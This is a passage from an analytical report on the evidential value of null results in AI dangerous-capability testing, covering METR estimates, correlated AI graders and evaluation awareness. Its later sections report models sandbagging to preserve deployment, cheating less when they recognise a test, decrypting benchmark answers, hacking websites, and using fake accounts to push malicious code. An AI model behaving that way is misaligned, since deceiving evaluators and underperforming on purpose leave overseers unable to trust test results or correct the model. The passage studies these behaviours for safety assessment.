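METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, since Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models, and on "a small amount" of additional evidence from Anthropic suggesting that Mythos 5 was roughly on that trend. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations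 and information from the developer. A second evaluator with equally short access, the same trend data and the same evidence from Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion, so its agreement would have added little.

Hard tasks had been running short for some time. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) states that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. The next month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that the suite was nearly saturated. Cotra added that it has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had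 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," as quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI.

*How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's test had only six tasks that take a person two to four hours, most of them hacking contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. Its author suspects that the length of the tasks had little to do with this. Hacking is a dual-use skill that AI companies were treating with caution in early 2025, so Anthropic may have trained the model less for it. If so, the six failures had a common cause and are weak evidence about whether the model could do other kinds of work that take a person three hours. The post adds that the public task descriptions could help a developer train for the test, which would raise scores.

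METR has since replaced part of its method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, warned that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

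These null results are informative because the earlier, automatically scored tasks tested judgement least well. But a computer can't mark this kind of work, so the results depend on the people who do. METR's staff wrote the assignment and decided what counted as a useful evaluation. A team with other priorities might have found some of the proposals useful, or drawn better ones from the same models. More assignments marked by the same judges would not settle that, so a second organisation's verdict would be valuable. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, said that a full understanding would take much more work.

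### Independence or access

The usual argument for outside evaluators is that they have less reason than the developer to want tests to find nothing dangerous. Kaur writes that better methods do not resolve the developer's conflict of interest. She proposes that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets and check whether a developer's tests are strong enough to support its claims. Readers can seldom check the strength of the tests from published reports. In nine public documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

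But an evaluator that works less closely with the developer knows less, and so may miss more. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes what closer access added to METR's tests of GPT-5 before release. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

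In the earlier table, ordinary outside teams miss 10% of one kind of capable model and 90% of the other. Suppose that a team with close access misses 20% of capable models. Eight ordinary teams together would still miss 21.5%, so it would take nine to do better than the one team with close access. If the ordinary teams were fully independent, three would be enough. The case for giving one outside team better access is therefore stronger when the teams tend to miss the same models.

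That access makes the evaluator dependent on what the developer tells it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's information is badly misleading, perhaps by honest mistake, and that every team relying on it would then miss the capability. The single informed team's miss probability rises from 20% to 24%, which is still better than six ordinary teams. But however many teams use the information, the chance that they all miss the capability is at least 5%, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20.

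Close access can also make the evaluator's work harder for others to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back details that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot assess those interpretations without seeing the evidence.

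The assessment was about research speed, not a null result on a dangerous capability. If a developer redacted a capability evaluation in the same way, the evaluator might be less likely than any outsider to miss the capability, but outsiders would have to take that on trust. A team that tests the model without the developer's information is useful even if it is less capable, because a misleading checklist answer cannot affect its result.

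## Do results from several models count separately?

When a developer tests a new model, its predecessors have usually failed the same dangerous-capability tests, and a safety argument can cite all those null results together. Evaluators may also have several AI models grade the new model's answers and count each grader as a separate opinion. Both practices treat the models as unrelated, but many belong to one model lineage, meaning they are related by developer, base model, training data or distillation.

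A base model is a model that has gone through initial training on a huge body of text. Developers often make several products from one base model by varying the post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the new model can pick up the other's skills and mistakes. Unrelated companies still train on much of the same public internet.

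Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

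### Five versions, five null results

Suppose each new version in a lineage has a 10% chance of being the first with a dangerous capability, and later versions keep it. Evaluators test each of the first five versions once, using a test that misses a capable model half the time, and get five null results. The table shows several ways to calculate the chance that the fifth version has the capability.

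| Calculation | Chance that the fifth version has the capability |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 41% |
| Using only the test of the fifth version | 26% |
| Using all five tests, allowing for growth | 11% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the tests share a blind spot | 16% |
| Treating all five as tests of the fifth version | 2% |

The last row makes the pooling error by multiplying five likelihood ratios of 2, even though a test of the second version could not have found a capability that arrived with the fifth. The older null results still help, but mainly by making it less likely that the capability arrived early and went unnoticed. As more versions return null results, the chance that the latest one has the capability settles at about 11%, because each null result only offsets the risk that the new version has added. The next version has a chance of about 20% before testing.

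Failures from models of different strengths are even harder to pool. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs written by AI models. On one problem, 254 solutions had the same timeout fault. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models never made the mistake. Most of those failures are therefore evidence about four weak models rather than about AI programming in general.

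### When the tests fall behind

The five-version example assumes that the test works equally well on every version. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when it doesn't. They place danger on a single scale and let r(y) stand for the rate at which tests detect a model's ability at level y. The estimated capability is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If a model has passed the danger threshold y\* and reached a true level y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

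P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y

Only tests at levels between the threshold and the model's true capability can show that the model has crossed the threshold, so the chance of missing it depends on the amount of testing in that range.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. One test suite has a constant detection rate and a chance of just under 10% of missing a model at level 10. This matches a rate of 0.5 per level, since 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and e⁻²·⁵ is 8%. In a second case the rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to write new tests. Adding up the rate from level 5 to level 10 then gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold is well beyond level 6, the chance passes 80%.

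The estimate also falls further behind as capability grows. With the same rates, a model whose true level is 6 gets an average estimate of 4.1, and one whose true level is 10 gets 5.4. The estimate rises by 1.3 while the true level rises by 4, so anyone looking only at the results would think that progress had slowed. Bova and colleagues describe a policy scenario in which a government can't tell whether danger is growing more slowly or testing has become too sparse to detect the growth.

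Their simulation also assumes that results from unchanged tests carry over from one version to the next. Running last year's suite on this year's model therefore provides no new information, except from tests that were too hard for the old model but not for the new one. An evaluator who reports the repeated results as new null results counts the same evidence twice.

Bova and colleagues warn that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out real detection rates from published evaluations. For example, they assume that dangerous skills fall on one scale. They also assume that newly added tests give results independent of the old ones, which is generous if the same people write both. Based on their simulation, they advise splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests at the danger threshold, because testing only near the frontier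 lets the error grow over time, while testing only at the threshold hides a model's approach to it.

### Null results that cover weaker models

A null result carries over better from a stronger model to a weaker one than the reverse. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that under Europe's code for general-purpose AI, a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together can show that the largest is safe, apply similar safeguards to the others, and then have little more to do for them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued similarly in its February 2026 risk report that if Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, the risk from its less capable models was very low too.

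Testing only the strongest model in a family can clear the others only if that model is also the strongest at the dangerous skill. A small model with specialist training in biology might outperform a larger one in that field. The evidence on the strongest model also has to be stronger, because a mistake about it can lead to wrongly clearing the whole family. In Anthropic's case, most of the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for them to show its limits. METR reports that the company's finding rested mostly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff.

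### Trends as evidence about the next model

A developer can reasonably argue that its models have improved at a steady pace, so the next one will probably be only a little better than the last. This partly answers the worry about growth. If evaluators knew that each version had a 1% rather than a 10% chance of gaining a capability, the earlier null results would be much more reassuring.

Null results alone can't show such a trend, because every model scores zero. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a model's success rate on each step rises over four versions from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 1%, 12% and 36%. An evaluator who scores each step will see steady improvement from the start, while one who records only completed attacks will probably see nothing from the first two versions and then be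 surprised.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the time horizon, a measure that changes from one model to the next. The model's estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fitted the trend. METR then projected the horizon forward, combining its uncertainty about that estimate with the growth rates of OpenAI's past models and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had used similar models internally before the release. The pessimistic end of the projection, the 97.5th percentile, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so it judged that further development over the next six months posed low risk if the trend held.

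By March 2026, METR had already published a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so there was less room than that projection might suggest. The estimate was for another company's model and used a revised task suite, so it doesn't refute the projection for OpenAI, but it does show why the margin below the danger level has to be wide.

The points on a trend line can also share an error. METR notes that its uncertainty about different models is highly correlated because they all attempt the same tasks. When it removed seven faulty tasks, its estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. This kind of flaw barely affects the slope but makes the whole line too low. If time horizons double every four months and the line should be 28% higher, models reach any given horizon about six weeks earlier than the chart shows. In January 2026, METR added that the range of tasks its suite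 represents isn't well defined, and that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

New training methods can change how fast capabilities improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated. This seemed to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have set the upper bound on later models' capabilities too low. Epoch AI also cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to check, so trends in programming or mathematics may be a poor guide to some dangerous skills.

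It can be unclear for months whether a trend has broken. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview on the faster post-2024 trend in Epoch's index. But in Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses more benchmarks, the slope had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analysts placed the bend, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers. Whether the bend will last matters more for forecasting the next model than what caused it.

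A trend is useful evidence when the scores still have room to rise, they track performance on the steps of the dangerous task, the developer's methods and computing power are growing at the usual pace, and the forecast covers a short period. Outsiders can check the scores more easily than the developer's plans. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's assurance that the results were consistent with the company's growth in computing power and did not verify this independently.

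### Several AI models as judges

Evaluators who use AI models to grade answers often choose several from different companies, hoping that the models' mistakes will cancel out. Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake. Among 71 models, two that were both wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

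Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. In the larger set, a shared architecture added another 8 points. In the smaller set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Companies that compete to build the best model may therefore be producing judges that are more alike.

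Models agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement still averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. They measured likeness by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. This measure modestly predicted shared errors even after they controlled for similarity of meaning and for ability, so evaluators might use it to choose a varied panel of models.

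Four other studies measured correlations between judges or forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had models check product descriptions at Amazon. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave models 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The last column of the table shows the result of the effective-number formula used earlier for clustered attempts.

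| Study | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, each with 3 prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. The correlation between models from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between models from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues also found similar correlations between frontier judges from the same provider (0.40) and from different providers (0.42).

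Changing the prompt helps less than changing the model. In the Amazon study, the correlation was 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. All 21 judges together did better than any single one, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge matched or beat the panel. The Amazon result may make the panel look better than it is. The researchers accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel agreed with them.

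Spiro's 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. The error in a forecast is the predicted probability minus what happened, and what happened is the same for every forecaster. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 20% chance to an event that then occurred would have identical errors. Questions with extreme errors can also inflate a correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities, and the average correlation fell from 0.83 to about 0.65 when outliers were given less weight. Even so, on one of that study's data sets, averaging all 15 models left the bias as large as before, though independent errors would have cut it almost fourfold.

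Adding weak judges to a panel can increase variety but reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones, and adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges in the table.

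### From wrong answers to missed capabilities

All these studies count wrong answers or poor judgments, not tests that missed a capability. If several models give the same wrong answer because they all lack some piece of knowledge, null results for all of them are correct. A correlation of 0.39 or 0.56 is therefore not the chance that two capability tests miss the same capable model.

The findings are more relevant when AI models grade the tests. Suppose three AI graders decide whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and each wrongly rejects 10% of working instructions. If their errors were independent, all three would reject the same working instructions 0.1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the frontier judges in the table, all three would do so 4.5% to 6% of the time, depending on how the shared errors were distributed. Three rejections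 would then favour absence by a factor of about 20 instead of 1,000, even if the graders never accepted instructions that don't work. Tests avoid this problem when a computer can check the result directly, such as whether a model broke into a test network.

Evaluators might also use several AI models to write attack prompts. Models trained on similar text could well overlook the same attacks, but none of these studies measured that.

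A grader can also be less capable than the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It gave too little to more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore record a failure on a task the new model had solved.

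## What if the model recognises that it is being tested?

A null result can come from faults in the evaluation, such as a missing debugger, a shared task set or a weak AI grader. It can also occur because the model recognises the test and holds back. Researchers call the recognition "evaluation awareness" and the deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model that recognises a test may still answer as well as it can.

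Evaluators can change the prompts, hire another team or write new tasks, but everything they produce is still a test. A second team may supply a tool that the first one forgot, but if the model fails dangerous tasks whenever it thinks it is being tested, the second team's work only helps if the model mistakes it for ordinary use. Sandbagging is therefore the broadest of the shared blind spots, because it can affect every elicitation method, team and task set that the model recognises as a test.

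### One policy behind every result

Kaur puts the point in terms of information. Suppose that a model, once it infers that it is under test, adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation, such as answering normally or failing every dangerous task. Whether the model is dangerous affects which policy it adopts, and the policy determines the results. If the results have no other connection to the danger, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

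I(danger; all results) ≤ I(danger; policy)

I(X; Y) is mutual information, the average amount of information an observer gains about X by learning Y. The theorem holds because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Kaur concludes that the policy limits how much any combination of results can show, however strong each result would be as evidence on its own.

The same limit applies to the likelihood ratio. If a capable model has a 20% chance of adopting the policy "fail every dangerous task", null results can favour absence by at most a factor of 5, as in the earlier blind-spot formula with c = 0.2. Unlike the earlier blind spot, this one includes tests nobody has written yet. Kaur measures evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Ten independent null results that each halve the odds that the model has the capability carry 10 bits in total, but ten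 that are all subject to this 20% chance carry at most 2.3.

The cap depends on Kaur's condition that everything passes through the one policy. It does not apply to tests that the model does not recognise, or to evidence from sources other than the model's behaviour under test.

How often a model recognises tests, and whether recognising one makes it more likely to recognise the others, therefore both matter. The table assumes that a capable model fails every test it recognises and that an unrecognised test misses the capability half the time. It shows how much ten null results lower an initial 30% chance that the capability is present.

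| Chance of recognising a test | Likelihood ratio, each test recognised separately | Likelihood ratio, all recognised or none | Chance present, separately | Chance present, all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 165 | 5.0 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 40% | 35 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| 75% | 3.8 | 1.3 | 10.1% | 24.3% |
| 95% | 1.3 | 1.05 | 25.0% | 28.9% |

A published rate of evaluation awareness therefore can't be used as the value of c. A model that recognises 40% of tests, each independently, will almost certainly miss at least one in a set of ten. If the tests share some giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, the "all or none" columns are closer to the truth. At very high rates the distinction hardly matters, and ten null results provide almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

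### Awareness on tests of misalignment

Most of the published evidence comes from misalignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The worry in these tests is that a model will behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk on work that Apollo Research did with OpenAI, compares early and late versions of one experimental model during a long run of reinforcement learning. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, and some of the alignment training also at least doubled it. When the researchers removed this awareness, the models behaved covertly more often, and when they added it, less often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that awareness affected the behaviour the tests were supposed to measure. Hobbhahn concludes that traditional safety evaluations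 now give a much weaker signal.

Anthropic has since reported higher rates using a different method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). These figures are not comparable with Hobbhahn's. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is what a reader most needs to know.

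In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) measured this effect in a small experiment. The task was a honeypot, which gives the model a tempting opportunity to cheat, and peralice ran it with and without one extra line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator whose test was that easy to recognise would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its lower cheating rate seemed to be confined to tasks that looked like tests.

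Without an experiment of that kind, evaluators cannot tell from the scores whether a model has been trained better or has become better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. They agree that newer models behaved better, but not on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

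### Awareness on tests of capability

A null result would be weaker evidence that a dangerous capability is absent if the model scored lower because it recognised the test, but there is limited evidence that models do this.

OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or overseen. In o3 and newer models, this reasoning increased during parts of the training meant to improve capabilities. The increase appeared on capability evaluations and in games as well as on alignment tests. These models therefore do think about grading when evaluators measure their abilities, but they may well use that reasoning to score higher.

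Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers. This awareness inflated its score, which would make a capability look present when it might not be.

Some models have reportedly held back on tests. Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of openly stated evaluation awareness it had seen, according to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and it deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) refers to recent results in which language models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capabilities. Such a model would be especially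 hard to evaluate for dangerous abilities, because its ordinary benchmark scores would look normal.

These reports show that sandbagging happens, but they don't give the size of the drop on a dangerous task. The main result of the UK institute's auditing game of December 2025, which supplied the earlier comparison of elicitation methods, was that the auditing team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, even though it could examine the models' outputs and internals and train them further. The auditors knew that some of their models might be sandbagging, so an evaluator facing one new model has less to go on. However, the game's builders also hid the underperformance more carefully than ordinary training might.

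### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has had to deal with these problems in arguing that its own models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

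The first of the argument's eight main claims is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic defines a covert capability as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. Many of the later claims depend on the inference that severe misalignment is probably absent because Anthropic has not seen it. That inference would fail if models could hide misalignment well. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims fail if the first is false, so the conclusion about misalignment depends on a claim about capability.

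The evidence that models lack strong covert capabilities is a set of null results. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, lists four kinds of test on which models did poorly: reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). He objects that these findings hold "in evals", a caveat he likens to "in mice" on a medical result. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests too.

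The objection is more serious for tests of deception than for tests of hacking, because skill at deceiving overseers also helps a model hide that skill from the tests. The miss probability is therefore highest for the models that the tests exist to find. Anthropic can reply that if covert ability grows gradually, some earlier model should have been good enough to show it but not yet good enough to hide it. Anthropic does cite its experience with earlier models, but in support of a different claim, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and if covert ability did so, there would be no such earlier model.

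Anthropic names two other limitations that bear directly on null results: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It still argues that awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, the set of behavioural tests it runs before release. Mowshowitz doubts this, because awareness would undermine the assessment much more if the model were in fact dangerously misaligned.

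Suppose awareness of being tested would spoil the assessment for 10% of ordinary models but for 80% of dangerously misaligned ones. The 10% does not affect how strong the evidence from a clean result is, since ordinary models would have passed anyway. The 80% is the probability of missing a dangerous model, so it limits the likelihood ratio to 1.25. An average over the models Anthropic has tested, most of which are presumably not dangerous, would not reveal the 80% figure.

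Anthropic also relies on monitoring what its models do in internal use, which is evidence from outside the tests. Mowshowitz points to a lapse. In one evaluation the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Although the models were not trying to hide, Anthropic noticed only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz doubts the value of the tests offered for Claim 1, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now and expects it to become less true over time.

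### METR's reviews

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, and it rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

In their October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its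 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The method would probably report low risk whether the risk was low or high, so its likelihood ratio is near 1 and METR's agreement could not have come from it. That agreement came from a separate judgement about what the models could do. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently test the models or the monitoring. Anthropic could veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

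Jurkovic and colleagues thus reached a conclusion about misalignment mostly through evidence about capability, which sandbagging would distort. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. On 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators considered the same July models with far more access to non-public data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews do not conflict, because skill at research is different from skill at subverting oversight. Still, an argument from limited capability has to be made again for each new model, using tests that the model has not learned to fail.

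### Scores that stay on trend

Evaluators have some ways to look for sandbagging apart from the dangerous-capability tests themselves. Suppose a capable model hides with probability c, and a further check comes back clean. The most that a long run of null results can then favour absence is

ceiling = P(clean check | absent) ÷ (c × P(clean check | capable and hiding))

With c = 0.2 and no check, the ceiling is 5. A check raises the ceiling only if it would usually detect a model that was hiding the capability.

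One such check compares a new model's scores with the trend in its predecessors' scores. The argument is that a model that held back would fall below the trend. METR (2026) used trends in this way in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on the capabilities of earlier models. It also ran a small number of its own evaluations over ten business days.

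Suppose honest models stay on trend 90% of the time, and a model holding back on everything would stay on trend 25% of the time. The ceiling then rises from 5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.25), or 18. But a model could hide one dangerous ability without failing 212 ordinary benchmarks. If it underperforms only on the dangerous tasks, it might stay on trend 80% of the time, and the ceiling would be only 5.6.

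A trend on the dangerous tasks themselves would be more informative, provided earlier models scored above zero. It would still miss holding back if every model in the lineage had done so by a similar amount, because the whole trend line would be too low. The check is best at finding a sudden change, such as a model that scores well on general programming but unexpectedly badly on exploits. That discrepancy could also occur even if the model was not holding back, for example because its training avoided hacking.

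### Training that rewards effort

Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model that held back on every task would earn less reward, so training should push it to try harder. This is a good reason to doubt that a highly trained model is sandbagging on everything, and it doesn't rely on the model's own reports about itself.

However, this pressure applies only where training rewards success. Companies reward models for success at programming and mathematics, but seldom for attacking computer systems on request, which they often train models to refuse. An evaluator can supply the missing pressure by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, which worked on the artificially locked models described earlier.

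General training may also make models more likely to recognise tests. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading increased during capability training, and the rise from 2% to 20.6% in Hobbhahn's comparison occurred during reinforcement learning. The training that reduces general underperformance also seems to teach models to notice when they are being graded, which selective sandbagging requires.

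An unsuspicious trend and a history of reward-based training should therefore not count as two independent checks. Both are good at ruling out a model that underperforms on everything, but can miss one that underperforms only on tests of dangerous skills. Once either has ruled out general underperformance, the other adds little evidence.

Mowshowitz raises a different possibility, that a model may put less effort into some kinds of work without any plan to deceive. He thinks deliberate sandbagging on safety research would probably come to light over time, but he is much less sure that weak motivation, which he says clearly exists to some extent, would do so. An evaluator who searched the model's reasoning for scheming would find none, but the test would still understate the model's ability.

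### Inspecting the model's internals

Kaur's cap applies to evidence that passes through the model's policy under test. Reading the numbers inside a running model could get round the cap, because they are not answers the model has chosen to give. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read those numbers, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represented them as artificial.

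Inspection can reveal that a model recognises a test even when the model doesn't say so. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers used inspection to find that Claude Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning. This finding weakens METR's check for sandbagging in GPT-5, which relied partly on the model's reasoning.

But a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. A probe that separates two sets of prompts shows that the model's internal activations differ between them. That difference could reflect formatting or style, and the probe doesn't show that the model uses it to decide how hard to try. Anthropic's audit scores are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour because they require a link between awareness and a concrete choice, but they describe behaviour in misalignment audits rather than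 capability tests. If a model fails a hacking test, the evaluator can't determine from a high awareness score whether it could have solved the task.

The value of inspection also depends on how often it misses models that are hiding a capability. If it caught 90% of hiding models and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones, a clean inspection would raise the ceiling from 5 to 45. If it caught only 40%, with the same rate of false flags, the ceiling would be 7.5. Evaluators can estimate the miss rate only on models known to be sandbagging, and the auditors in the UK institute's game could not reliably identify the sandbagging models even with access to internals. Better tools may be possible, but a clean inspection, like a hacking test that the model fails, is a null result from a method that sometimes misses what it is looking for.

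## What do the null results on AI help with biological weapons add up to?

Researchers have tested several times whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and these tests have produced a series of null results. Most of the tests are uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. A trial can miss a capability if the participants do not know how to get it out of the model.

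### Two reports from January 2024

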